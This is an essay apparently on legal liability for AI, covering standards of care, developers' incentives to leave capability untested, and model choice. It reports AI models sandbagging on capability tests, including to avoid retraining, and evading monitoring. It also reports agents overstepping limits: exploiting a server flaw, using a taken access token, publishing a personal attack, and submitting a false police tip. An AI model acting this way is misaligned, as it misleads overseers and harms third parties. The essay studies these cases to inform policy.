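Firms that sell or use AI fit some parts of these models better than ordinary people do. Few drivers calculate whether a glance in the mirror is worthwhile, but a company that processes ten million prescriptions can measure what a check costs and how many errors it finds. Courts can obtain some of the same figures by running the AI again. They will find it much harder to estimate what training a better one would have cost, which they need to know to judge a firm by the capability it should have acquired.

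The assumption that one firm pays for everything is less realistic. A developer may pay to turn Weak into Strong while a pharmacy pays for the checks and the damages. The pharmacy receives the saving, and the developer gets a share only if it can charge more for the better model. If they split the $5 saving in case A evenly, the developer receives $2.50 for an improvement worth $7 to society. Customers may also value the better model for other reasons, such as speed. Liability for missed drug interactions probably has little effect on how much a leading laboratory spends on general capability. It is more likely to affect narrower work, such as teaching a model the foreign brand names of drugs.

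Liability insurance won't necessarily provide the missing incentive. Ben-Shahar and Porat point out that insurers set premiums by the damages they expect to pay, and those damages depend on the legal standard. If the law requires two checks from everyone, an insurer has no reason to offer Strong's firm a discount for a third check in case A, or for having the safer model in case B, because it expects to pay nothing either way.

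Finally, the calculations assume that no single firm can change a common standard. That is reasonable for drivers, but only a few companies build the most capable models, and one company's improvement could raise what courts expect of all of them. Suppose everyone in case A uses Weak under a common standard of two checks. One firm develops Strong, and the courts respond by requiring three. The innovator's bill falls from $8 to $3, so it saves $5 instead of the $6 it would have saved if the standard had stayed at two. Its rivals' bills rise from $8 to $12. The innovator then has a $9 cost advantage, and may want the courts to adopt the higher standard even though it makes Weak's users run a check that isn't worth its cost.

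## Incentives to hide capability or leave it unmeasured

If courts judge an AI by what it can do, the developer is usually best placed to measure that. But the developer may have to pay more if the AI scores high, so it could avoid testing, or test with a poor prompt and little computing time and report the low result. A model could also underperform on a test without anyone at the developer wanting it to.

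Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a capability test, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it unprompted. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary failure and from refusing for safety reasons. A sandbagging model can do the task but suppresses that ability in some contexts, such as tests. A developer that never tests its model isn't sandbagging, because there is no score to distort.

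### Who gains from a low score

Under an own-capability standard, a developer can gain by leaving its model's capability unmeasured, as well as by reporting a low score. In case A, where capability makes checks cheaper, Strong's firm saves money if the court mistakes Strong for Weak. The temptation is limited because a patient's expert may be able to run Strong and find that it catches the interaction 98 times in 100. The firm also wants pharmacies to know how good Strong is, since that is why they buy it.

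Neither limit works as well for abilities that a firm doesn't sell. The company behind a garden shop's chatbot has no commercial reason to test whether the chatbot recognises dangerous drug interactions. If a test showed that it did so 95 times in 100, the company would take on a legal duty and probably wouldn't attract any more customers. An injured customer's expert could run the same test after the accident, but the company could truthfully reply that it hadn't known about the ability. An own-capability standard would probably discourage testing most in cases like this.

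An asymmetric standard reduces the incentive to hide capability but doesn't remove it. Suppose every prescription checker must catch 90 out of 100 drug interactions, as competent pharmacists do, and a better checker must also make reasonable use of its extra ability. A firm whose checker can't reach 90 gains nothing by hiding its ability, because low ability is no excuse. But a firm whose checker can catch 98 could still report 90 to avoid the additional duty.

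Under a peer benchmark, a developer has much less reason to hide what its model can do, because its own score doesn't set the standard it must meet and a low score may be evidence against it. But developers as a group benefit if the benchmark stays lenient. Suppose five firms with equal market shares sell checkers that miss 8 interactions in 100, and each could halve its misses with a better prompt. If nobody looks for the prompt, the average stays at 8 and every firm meets it. If one firm finds and uses it, the average falls to (4 + 4 × 8) ÷ 5 = 7.2, and the other four firms fail.

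Those four would prefer the prompt to stay undiscovered. The firm that finds it may not mind, since its rivals' new liability gives it a cost advantage. The shared interest therefore doesn't guarantee silence, but it is more dangerous among a handful of AI laboratories than it would be among thousands of pharmacies, because a few firms can more easily avoid exposing each other's shortcomings. A human benchmark largely avoids the problem, since AI developers have little control over how well pharmacists perform. But under that benchmark, a firm whose model already beats the pharmacists has little reason to find out how much better the model could be.

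No standard gives the model a financial reason to underperform. But if it underperforms anyway, an own-capability standard may reduce what the law requires of its developer. The developer would have done nothing dishonest and would have little reason to investigate.

### Liability and the decision to test

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating whether their models are dangerous. A test result may help a claimant prove that a model can cause the kind of harm she suffered. It may also show that the developer knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. The developer can cite its testing as evidence of care, but the claimant can use the same records against it. Bad results also hurt a company's reputation, so it might avoid testing even if nobody could sue.

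These incentives exist for other dangerous products, but regulators often counter them by requiring manufacturers to test or disclose. AI developers face much less regulation of this kind, despite recent state laws on safety frameworks. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because the companies that build frontier models hold most of the expertise and information about them.

The strength of the disincentive depends on how courts treat ignorance. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to learn about the risks they create. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes gets the full benefit of any information that helps it avoid harm, just as it does with ordinary precautions.

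The special test for foreign brand names shows how this differs from negligence. The test costs $200,000, and a new checker has a 50% chance of having a flaw that will cause $1 million of harm. Suppose fixing the flaw costs $100,000. A firm that tests, and fixes any flaw it finds, spends an average of $250,000 ($200,000 plus half of $100,000) and prevents $500,000 of expected harm, so the test is worthwhile for society.

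| Rule | Firm's expected cost without the test | Firm's expected cost with the test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $500,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, judged by what the firm knew | $0 | $250,000 | No |
| Negligence, judged by what reasonable testing would have found | $500,000 | $250,000 | Yes |

Strict liability works less well if victims struggle to prove what injured them. If just 3 in 10 injured patients could show that the checker was responsible, skipping the test would cost the firm only $150,000 on average, so the firm would skip it. Ramakrishnan gives an example of how this problem could affect a model's release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs that might connect the model to a cyberattack. If it lets anyone download the model, misuse becomes more likely, but victims will find the connection harder to prove. Under negligence,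 but not strict liability, choosing the riskier release without a good reason can itself count against the developer.

Requiring firms to publish what they find can make matters worse, because a duty to disclose product risks reduces the incentive to learn about them (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012). Suppose the firm is strictly liable and announcing a flaw would cost it $600,000 in lost sales. Testing would then cost $200,000 plus half of $700,000, or $550,000, which is more than the $500,000 it risks by not testing.

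Ramakrishnan's case rests on this kind of reasoning and on experience with toxic substances and other dangerous products, not on data about AI laboratories. Competition may matter more than liability. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after an OpenAI chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch a day before a Google model. OpenAI replies that it tested thoroughly. If the allegation is true, OpenAI feared Google more than it feared being sued. The lawsuit also illustrates how negligence law can encourage testing, since a jury may punish a company for rushing it. As Ramakrishnan notes, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that following the best testing practices offers some protection.

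### What happened with pollution audits

American environmental law offers some evidence. Companies that check their own emissions face a similar choice, because an audit may reveal violations that the government can penalise. After Colorado took action against the brewer Coors over violations that the company had discovered and reported itself, businesses complained that reporting their own violations had become too risky. In response, some states made audit reports privileged, which keeps them out of legal proceedings, or gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they disclosed.

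The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these state laws, partly because they kept information from the public. It adopted a narrower policy in 1995. Under this policy, the EPA reduces or cancels civil penalties when a facility finds a violation through a documented audit, discloses it and corrects it within 60 days (Stafford, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*).

Economists compared industries across the states from 1989 to 2003 to see what the different laws did. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, and government enforcement fell too. More sweeping immunity raised pollution, apparently because companies had less reason to prevent violations. These direct measurements of pollution are more useful than a count of reported violations, which could rise simply because companies were reporting more. However, states chose their own laws, and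 those that chose privilege may have differed in other ways.

It is less clear that protection made companies audit more. Another comparison found no significant difference in auditing rates between states with and without the privilege, and auditing had been growing quickly anyway. The violations companies disclosed also differed greatly from those inspectors found. Some companies may have reported minor problems to distract the government from serious ones, and there is evidence that disclosing made later inspections less likely.

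Researchers disagree about whether inspections encourage disclosure. One group found that facilities reported more often when they themselves had recently been inspected or prosecuted, while another found no such effect. If the threat of inspection does matter, the results may not carry over well to AI, because no inspector checks how many drug interactions an AI misses.

### When a developer holds its own model back

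A developer can make a model perform below its ability for reasons unrelated to liability. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against requests for help in building frontier language models. The company's policy was to limit the model's effectiveness on such requests without telling the user (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic wanted to avoid helping competitors that might have weaker safeguards. After a public outcry, it told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible.

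Although Anthropic was not trying to lower a legal standard, an outsider who tested Fable 5 on those tasks could have underestimated its ability, with no warning in the answers. Anthropic changed course within two days, which suggests that public criticism can work much faster than a lawsuit. That quick change was possible only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy in its documentation.

Visible safeguards can also complicate a test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5's safeguards flagged an evaluator's prompt in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Evaluators of the company's coding tool had to search separate logs to find out which model gave each answer. Evaluators who connected to Fable 5 directly received a refusal for a flagged prompt, and could either count it as a failure or retry the prompt with Opus. Two careful evaluators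 could therefore report different scores without either hiding anything.

### Models that underperform on tests

In most of the early experiments, researchers told models to fail. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) credits van der Weij and colleagues with introducing the term sandbagging to AI research in 2024. They instructed a model to answer incorrectly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it gave wrong answers to questions that it answered correctly under other instructions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that models could also fail the dangerous questions while keeping their general performance. These experiments showed that a developer could arrange for a model to underperform, but the models were only following instructions.

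Other researchers replaced the instruction with a consequence. In a test that *Lessons from a Chimp* describes, a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. Its score fell, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. In 2025 Apollo Research reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sandbagged in some tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5 was deceptive less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3, and its behaviour depended heavily on how strongly the prompt stated the goal.

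*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a similar design. The model learns that it has answered ten questions correctly and that one more correct answer will lead to training that removes some of its abilities. A single wrong answer could be an honest mistake, so the researchers compare the model's performance with and without this warning. The prompt also tells the model to underperform covertly, so a low score again partly reflects obedience.

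A harder question is whether an evaluator can spot a sandbagging model without knowing in advance which one it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger, which let the team prove the ability was still there. It left the other three honest, but gave two of them strange habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, one sandbagging model answered 8 without the trigger and 11, the correct answer, with it.

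A second team had to identify the sandbaggers. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It judged all three honest models to be sandbagging and confidently concluded that one of the sandbaggers was the only model fit for release. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly, slightly worse than chance.

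The training worked much better than those scores suggest. After training on a single worked example from the relevant test, both sandbagging models performed at full strength, although the team ran out of time to try this on every model and task. But honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Training on examples from a different task, or training the model not to refuse, did not reliably help.

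Taylor and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from either result. They studied only ten models, counting a practice round, and one team of evaluators. They also trained the models directly to sandbag, so restoring full performance may have been easier than it would be with a model that sandbags because of its own goals. However, a model that reasons openly about sandbagging may be easier to catch.

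*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tries a simpler test on small language models, one that psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 two-option questions should get about 50 right. Guessing would produce a score of 30 or lower less than once in 10,000 times, so a person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. The test missed small models told to underperform because they tended to favour answers in particular positions, which doesn't push the score below chance in the same way.

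AI companies now look for sandbagging before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes a check of 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. Another Claude model graded them, and a researcher reviewed the nine with the most worrying scores. In six of these, a version of Mythos 5 trained not to refuse considered refusing but then made a real effort. In two, its reasoning mentioned holding back on part of a hazardous biology task. In the last, the model decided not to game a benchmark. Anthropic concluded that the final model showed no concerning sandbagging, but it was somewhat less certain of its test results because the version trained not to refuse had sometimes considered refusing or holding back.

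For the next version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a smaller check of 800 transcripts, none of which scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader could recognise every case, finding none in 800 would suggest a true rate below about 0.4% on those tests. But the grader saw only what the model wrote. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was better than most earlier Claude models at controlling its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

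In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without being caught when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. The newsletter Transformer quotes the company's conclusion that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and is very worried that Astra is already doing this on safety tasks it doesn't like. His worry is a suspicion, since the experiment showed only that Astra can do this when pushed. Clean test results wouldn't rule it out, however, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

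*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* used sixteen tests of whether earlier frontier models could get around oversight and reason about their own circumstances, and found no concerning levels of either ability. It proposed that a model that fails such tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, but this argument assumes that the model tried to pass.

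### How a legal standard could reach a model

A model doesn't pay damages, so a court can't give it a reason to sandbag the way it can a company. Court rulings could lead a model to sandbag only through how the developer trains it or what it learns about the consequences of a test.

Training is the more realistic way for abilities to become hidden. Under an own-capability standard, a developer might try to remove abilities that bring legal duties, such as the garden chatbot's knowledge of medicines. Taylor and colleagues warn that shallow attempts to remove a dangerous ability may leave it in place but hidden. They also warn that a model trained not to refuse openly may learn to do the task badly instead. A developer could therefore report a low score in good faith even though the right prompt would still bring out the ability.

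Models could also learn about the law itself from the news and legal writing in their training data. A model trained on text linking high scores to stricter duties might underperform on a test. This is speculative, because the prompts in the experiments described the consequences directly. Those consequences, such as retraining, also affected the model itself, which gave it a much more obvious reason to underperform than its developer's legal bills would.

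### Judging by what reasonable testing would have found

A court could treat the developer as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Ramakrishnan cites a statement of the law that already applies this idea to drug companies, under which a company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

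In the special test example, this rule makes testing worth $250,000 to the firm instead of costing it $250,000. It also deals with weak testing, since a firm can't rely on a low score that came from a careless prompt. And it doesn't punish firms for skipping tests that aren't worth running, as this one wouldn't be if the chance of a flaw were only 10%.

A court should judge the firm's decision whether to test by what the firm could have known beforehand, because after an accident it is easy to think of a test that would have revealed the problem. If the court held the firm liable for every flaw that some test could have found, the firm would pay for the 10% flaw too, and the rule would come close to strict liability.

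If the developer keeps the old version of a model, an expert can run the missing test years later, so finding out what it would have shown is easier for AI than for most products. If she suspects sandbagging, she can first train a copy on a few examples of the task, as Taylor and colleagues recommend developers do. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improve with this training, but that matters less to a court than to someone trying to detect sandbagging, because the firm may have been careless to omit an inexpensive step that would have made the model safer, whatever the reason for its earlier performance.

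For the garden chatbot, the rule would put most of the responsibility on the developer. Few shops could justify paying for a pharmacology test, but a developer that supplies the same model to thousands of them can spread the cost.

### Duties to test and inferences from missing tests

A legislature or regulator could require certain tests. With a fixed list, courts wouldn't have to decide what was reasonable, and firms couldn't gain by staying ignorant. The list would also address Polinsky and Shavell's concern, because firms couldn't avoid disclosure by not testing. But a list covers only known dangers, and a firm can comply with it half-heartedly. A useful duty would have to specify how hard the developer must try to bring out the model's ability, including the tools and computing time it must use.

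Ramakrishnan favours a legal duty to investigate, with independent experts or officials able to check that developers carry it out properly. Liability could support such a duty. Ramakrishnan suggests, for example, that a developer that loses a negligence case should pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the example where only 3 in 10 injured patients can prove their case, doubling the damages would raise the cost of skipping the special test from $150,000 to $300,000, which is more than the $250,000 cost of testing and fixing the flaw.

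Another suggestion would penalise a developer after a catastrophe for not using a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm. This would encourage developers to copy good practice. Its weakness, shared by any peer benchmark, is that it would also give them a reason to hope that no rival adopts an expensive new safeguard.

Without a statute, a court could draw an adverse inference, assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. Courts usually do this when a party has destroyed or withheld a document. Applying it to tests that nobody ran would be a bigger step, and the court would need to limit it to tests a reasonable developer would have run, because a claimant could always name another test. In the example, where all injured patients can prove what harmed them, the inference would have to lead to liability in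 more than half of the cases with a flaw before testing became cheaper than not testing. The inference would do little about a firm that ran a weak test, because that firm has a result to show.

An inference could also help claimants prove causation. Weil argues that they will struggle to show that extra testing would have prevented an injury, since the developer might have tested the model and released it anyway. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules of proof when the defendant's carelessness makes it impossible to know whether it caused the harm. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not search for a crewman who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages. A developer that fails to look for a dangerous flaw is in a rather similar position to the captain.

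### Protecting disclosed results

The opposite approach is to make testing less risky for the developer. A law could bar claimants from using a disclosed test result to seek punitive damages if the developer fixed the problem promptly, much as the EPA reduces penalties for companies that disclose and promptly correct violations. This would reduce one of the main risks that Ramakrishnan identifies, and the developer would still have to compensate anyone its carelessness injured.

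Complete protection would be a mistake, because a firm that could escape all liability by publishing a flaw could save the $100,000 cost of the fix and leave patients with the $1 million of harm. The rise in pollution under sweeping immunity suggests that companies respond to such incentives. A privilege that kept test results out of court would also hurt patients more than a regulator, because a regulator can inspect a factory itself, while a patient may have no other evidence.

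A 60-day deadline might be too long for a checker that handles thousands of prescriptions a day. A developer that controls the software can often switch off a dangerous feature immediately, and the law could make protection depend on doing so. The law would also need to exclude trivial disclosures, or developers could publish a long list of harmless quirks without disclosing the serious flaw.

### Outside evaluators

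An independent evaluator has less reason than the developer to report a low score, although many evaluators depend on developers for access. Some developers already use independent evaluators. For example, the table of contents of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists an external evaluation by Apollo Research under sandbagging. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could encourage developers to hire credible independent evaluators by imposing extra damages on those that cause harm without having done so.

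Keeping the test secret from the developer can also help. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other partners, using encryption to prevent anyone from later using the confidential questions to train a model for the test. The main purpose was to prevent inflated scores from models that had already seen the questions. Secrecy would also stop a developer from training a model to fail particular questions, but it wouldn't stop a model from underperforming when it recognises a test.

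The auditing game suggests that an evaluator's independence is not enough. Its evaluators were skilled and had no reason to favour the models, yet they missed a sandbagging model and accused honest ones of sandbagging. They made progress only when they could train the models themselves, which requires far more access than a customer has. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a finished product may also end up measuring its safeguards, as some of Fable 5's testers did.

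## Which models get built, released and used

Instead of hiding a capability it doesn't want to be held responsible for, a developer can decline to build the capable model, keep that model for its own use, or sell a cheaper one. Firms that buy models have similar choices. A legal standard can therefore lead a firm to choose the wrong model, even if it makes the firm careful with the model it has.

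### Would a duty to use special skills discourage specialised models?

Section 8.08 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law on people who act for others, requires an agent to take the care that agents normally take in similar circumstances. It also takes account of any special skills or knowledge the agent has. In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt infers that an AI agent built for one field would owe more care there than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. He worries that well-funded developers, such as OpenAI and Google, might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to poorer firms, whose agents would be less reliable and less safe.

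The inference assumes that specialised agents are more skilled. Section 8.08 refers to the skills an agent has, whatever its developer built it for, so a general model that knows as much pharmacology as a prescription checker would owe the same care. Ramakrishnan contrasts narrow models, which learn from data about a single field, with the foundation models behind today's leading AI systems, which learn from much of the text on the internet. Some foundation models then get extra training on one field's data. Foundation models have arguably overtaken all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and in that field a developer would gain nothing by selling a general model instead of a specialised one. But success in cybersecurity doesn't show that general models match specialised ones at driving cars or reading X-rays, and Kolt's distinction still applies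 wherever they fall short.

It can also be hard to tell which kind a product is. A supplier might take a general model, add a drug database and a prompt about interactions, and sell the result to pharmacies as a prescription checker. Its skill would come from both the developer's training and the supplier's additions.

A rich developer may want to build a specialised agent even if it would owe a higher standard of care. If the stricter standard adds $2 per task in expected damages and customers will pay $3 more per task for the better agent, the developer will go ahead. The added damages may also be small, because the superior knowledge rule requires only reasonable use of a skill. Kolt presents the deterrent effect as a possibility and offers no evidence that it has happened. At least one large developer, Anthropic, has advertised special skills. It described Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its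 small and fast models, as particularly effective at coding and computer use.

Leaving specialised work to smaller firms would do the most damage if those firms trained weaker models of their own. Many would probably rent a leading developer's model instead. The model would then be just as good, but the testing and monitoring might be worse. A small firm is also less able to pay compensation for a serious injury. Kolt suggests allocating liability partly by who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. A large developer that supplied the underlying model and held its safety test results would often meet both conditions, so it would gain less by staying out of specialised work.

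The argument is most convincing if courts infer special skill from a product's label, because developers could then sell the same ability under a general-purpose label and be held to a lower standard of care. Courts can avoid this by starting from what the task requires.

### The choice of model as a precaution

Developers often sell several models at once and charge more for the more capable ones. A business choosing between them is deciding whether to pay for a precaution, as a pharmacy does when it considers a second check of prescriptions.

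To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the stronger model costs $1 per task and fails 1% of the time, while the cheaper one costs $0.02 and fails 3% of the time. The stronger model costs 98 cents more and prevents 2 failures in 100. Under the Hand formula, it is worth using when

0.98 < 0.02 × L,

which means when a failure costs more than $49. A shop that wants descriptions of its garden chairs can reasonably use the cheaper model. A pharmacy can't, if a failure could put a patient in hospital.

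The firm might also get better results from the cheaper model by running it twice, which costs 4 cents. If the second run corrects half of the failures, the failure rate falls to 1.5%. The stronger model then costs 96 cents more and prevents only one failure in 200, so it is worth using only if a failure costs more than $192. If a failure costs $100, the firm would be careless to run the cheaper model once but sensible to run it twice.

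Some evidence suggests that a more capable model can be the safer choice. Anthropic tested for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as claiming to have finished a task that was not done, in about 4,100 simulated sessions. Claude Opus 5.5 did better on most of them than Claude Sonnet 5.5, which belongs to a cheaper line of models. Another AI model reviewed the sessions, so the results depend partly on its judgment.

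More ability can also bring new dangers. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses for general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. That result includes no comparison with a weaker model, but a model that can't break into a computer won't do so by mistake, so the careful choice for a given task may not be the strongest model available.

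### How an own-capability standard rewards the cheaper model

Suppose that 8,000 of every 10,000 tasks are easy and 2,000 are hard. Both models fail on 0.5% of the easy tasks. The stronger model fails on 3% of the hard tasks and the cheaper one on 13%, which gives the same overall failure rates of 1% and 3%. The cheaper model also fails on every task that the stronger one fails on. Each failure does $1,000 of harm to somebody outside the firm. Suppose also that a court says a model "can" do a kind of task if it succeeds at least 90% of the time, and holds the firm liable only for failures at tasks its model can do.

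| Per 10,000 tasks | Stronger model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the model | $10,000 | $200 |
| Failures on easy tasks | 40 | 40 |
| Failures on hard tasks | 60 | 260 |
| Failures the firm pays for | 100 | 40 |
| Firm's total cost | $110,000 | $40,200 |
| Total cost to everyone | $110,000 | $300,200 |

The cheaper model succeeds on only 87% of hard tasks, so the court excuses all 260 of its failures on them. Choosing it saves the firm $69,800 but causes 200 more failures. Lowering the threshold to 85% would make the firm liable for those failures, but the firm could then look for a model that succeeds on 84% of hard tasks.

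Kolt quotes a similar warning that the operator of an AI program could avoid liability by failing to control it, because under agency law a person is less likely to be liable for an agent that acts more independently. In both cases, the law would reward a firm for a choice that increases the danger.

A peer benchmark gives the firm no such reward, because the same limit applies to both models. If the limit is 2%, the cheaper model fails. If it is 3%, both models pass, and the firm will use the cheaper one even for tasks where the better model is well worth its price.

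### Careless selection and careless entrusting

Under section 7.05(1) of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, as Kolt quotes it, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". Kolt suggests a comparable rule for the firms that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The court would ask whether the model was fit for the task, given how often it failed, how much harm a failure could do and what else the firm could have used. A model's known weakness would then be a reason not to choose it.

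In the example, a firm that carelessly chose the cheaper model would pay for the 200 failures the stronger one would have avoided. If this were the only rule, the stronger model would cost the firm $10,000 and the cheaper one $200,200. An injured person could support her claim by having an expert run her task through the stronger model several times.

Adding this rule to the own-capability standard closes most of the gap. When a failure costs $1,000, the firm would pay $110,000 with the stronger model and $240,200 with the cheaper one, so it would correctly choose the stronger one. But it would prefer the stronger model only when a failure costs more than $70, although that model is better for society once a failure costs more than $49. The difference remains because 60 hard tasks defeat both models, and the firm pays for those failures only if it uses the stronger one. To remove the gap,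 the court would have to stop holding a firm that uses the stronger model liable for failures that no reasonable step would have prevented.

The rule also depends on what the firm could have known. A pharmacy that asked for test results on drug interactions and received false ones may have chosen carefully, and the supplier would be at fault. Models can also change after a customer has chosen them. Fortune reports that Anthropic faced complaints earlier in 2026 after it quietly changed its coding tool, Claude Code, in ways that developers thought made it worse. A customer can't easily reconsider its choice if nobody announces the change, so the model's developer should bear more of the responsibility.

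The related tort of negligent entrustment applies when someone hands a dangerous thing to a person unfit to use it, for example by lending a car to a drunk friend. It fits one of Ramakrishnan's examples, in which a developer gives a private party access to a powerful unreleased model that no safeguard can make safe from misuse. If that party plainly lacks the competence or disposition to use the model safely, the developer has been careless even though nothing is wrong with the model's design.

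A firm can also give a model too much freedom. Yao describes a case from February 2026 in which a volunteer software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent responded by writing and publishing a personal attack on him. Its operator had reportedly let it find bugs, reply to people and write blog posts with minimal prompting, and had not read the post before it went out. A more capable model might have written a more damaging attack. The obvious precaution was to require approval before the agent published anything about a named person.

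### Should it matter that a small model sent the false tip?

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch (Hutchinson, 2026, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

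The police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records, and it had never reached detectives. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". A negligence claim would probably fail for lack of injury, so suppose the tip had sent officers to an innocent man's home and he had been hurt.

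Under an own-capability standard, the man's claim would depend on whether Haiku could recognise that it was giving the police false evidence. To test this, engineers could show Haiku the web page and the message many times and ask whether submitting the message was acceptable. Anthropic would be liable if Haiku nearly always objected but not if it hardly ever did, even though the man's injury would be the same.

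A court reviewing the choice of model would start with the task. Anthropic describes Haiku as skilled at computer use, so it was not an obviously poor choice for filling in web forms. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that it also got a perfect score on Anthropic's test of agentic misalignment. But that test involves blackmail, and it is poor evidence of how a model will behave when it has to invent example tasks on live websites, some of which belong to the police.

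Using a larger model might not have solved the problem. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarises several incidents involving much stronger Claude models. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's scientific tool, so it exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", which it defines as working around a restriction "instead of stopping", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Haiku, by contrast, seems only to have been producing example content. A stronger model might have understood that it shouldn't send example content to a murder inquiry, but it might also have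 caused trouble that Haiku couldn't.

A simpler precaution would have worked with either kind of model. Anthropic could have forbidden form submissions in the instructions or blocked them in the software. Since the incidents, it has built tools that stopped every disclosed case in its tests, which shows that such a precaution was technically possible, though it built them after it knew what they had to catch. Faster monitoring would not have prevented the July tip, but it could have prevented a second one.

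The model's size should therefore count as evidence about what Anthropic ought to have done, because a firm that uses a less capable model on live websites has reason to allow it fewer actions and check its work sooner. Using a smaller model should not excuse the firm, which fits Ramakrishnan's view that a developer's liability shouldn't depend on which of its models gave the harmful answer.

### Keeping a stronger model back

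A laboratory may have both Strong and Weak and sell only Weak. An own-capability standard favours this choice if the court looks only at the model the laboratory sold, because Weak has lighter duties. A peer benchmark made up of models in use doesn't discourage the choice, because it leaves out Strong, which was never released.

If courts judged the laboratory's choice of model, they could consider why it withheld Strong. Suppose Strong would help criminals attack hospital computers, and no affordable safeguard would stop them. Selling Weak may then be the careful choice, if Weak is good enough for the job the laboratory sells it to do. If the laboratory withheld Strong only to lighten its duties, patients would lose a better checker and nobody would be any safer.

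Strict liability can lead developers to withhold models that are worth releasing. Suppose releasing a model would bring $100 million in benefits and, even with good safeguards, cause $50 million in harm through misuse. The developer would collect only $30 million of the benefits. The release would have a net benefit of $50 million, but a developer liable for all the harm would lose $20 million, so it would keep the model private. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it is more sensitive to benefits that the developer doesn't collect. If the total benefit were only $40 million, a court applying negligence could still find the release itself careless.

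A developer is still responsible for a model it keeps private. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer never releases a model but uses it to promote the company's chatbots on message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. Product liability law wouldn't apply because the developer never sold or distributed the model, but negligence law would if the danger was foreseeable.

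It is hard to tell how much liability influences decisions to release a model. Laboratories also consider security, competitors and the cost of running a large model, and any of these could explain why they withhold one.

### Sending requests to a cheaper or weaker model

A company with several models can use software, called a router, to decide which one answers each request. Routing can save a lot of money without causing more failures. In the example of easy and hard tasks, a perfect router would send the 8,000 easy tasks to the cheaper model and the 2,000 hard ones to the stronger model. That would cost $2,160, compared with $10,000 for using the stronger model for everything, and cause the same 100 failures.

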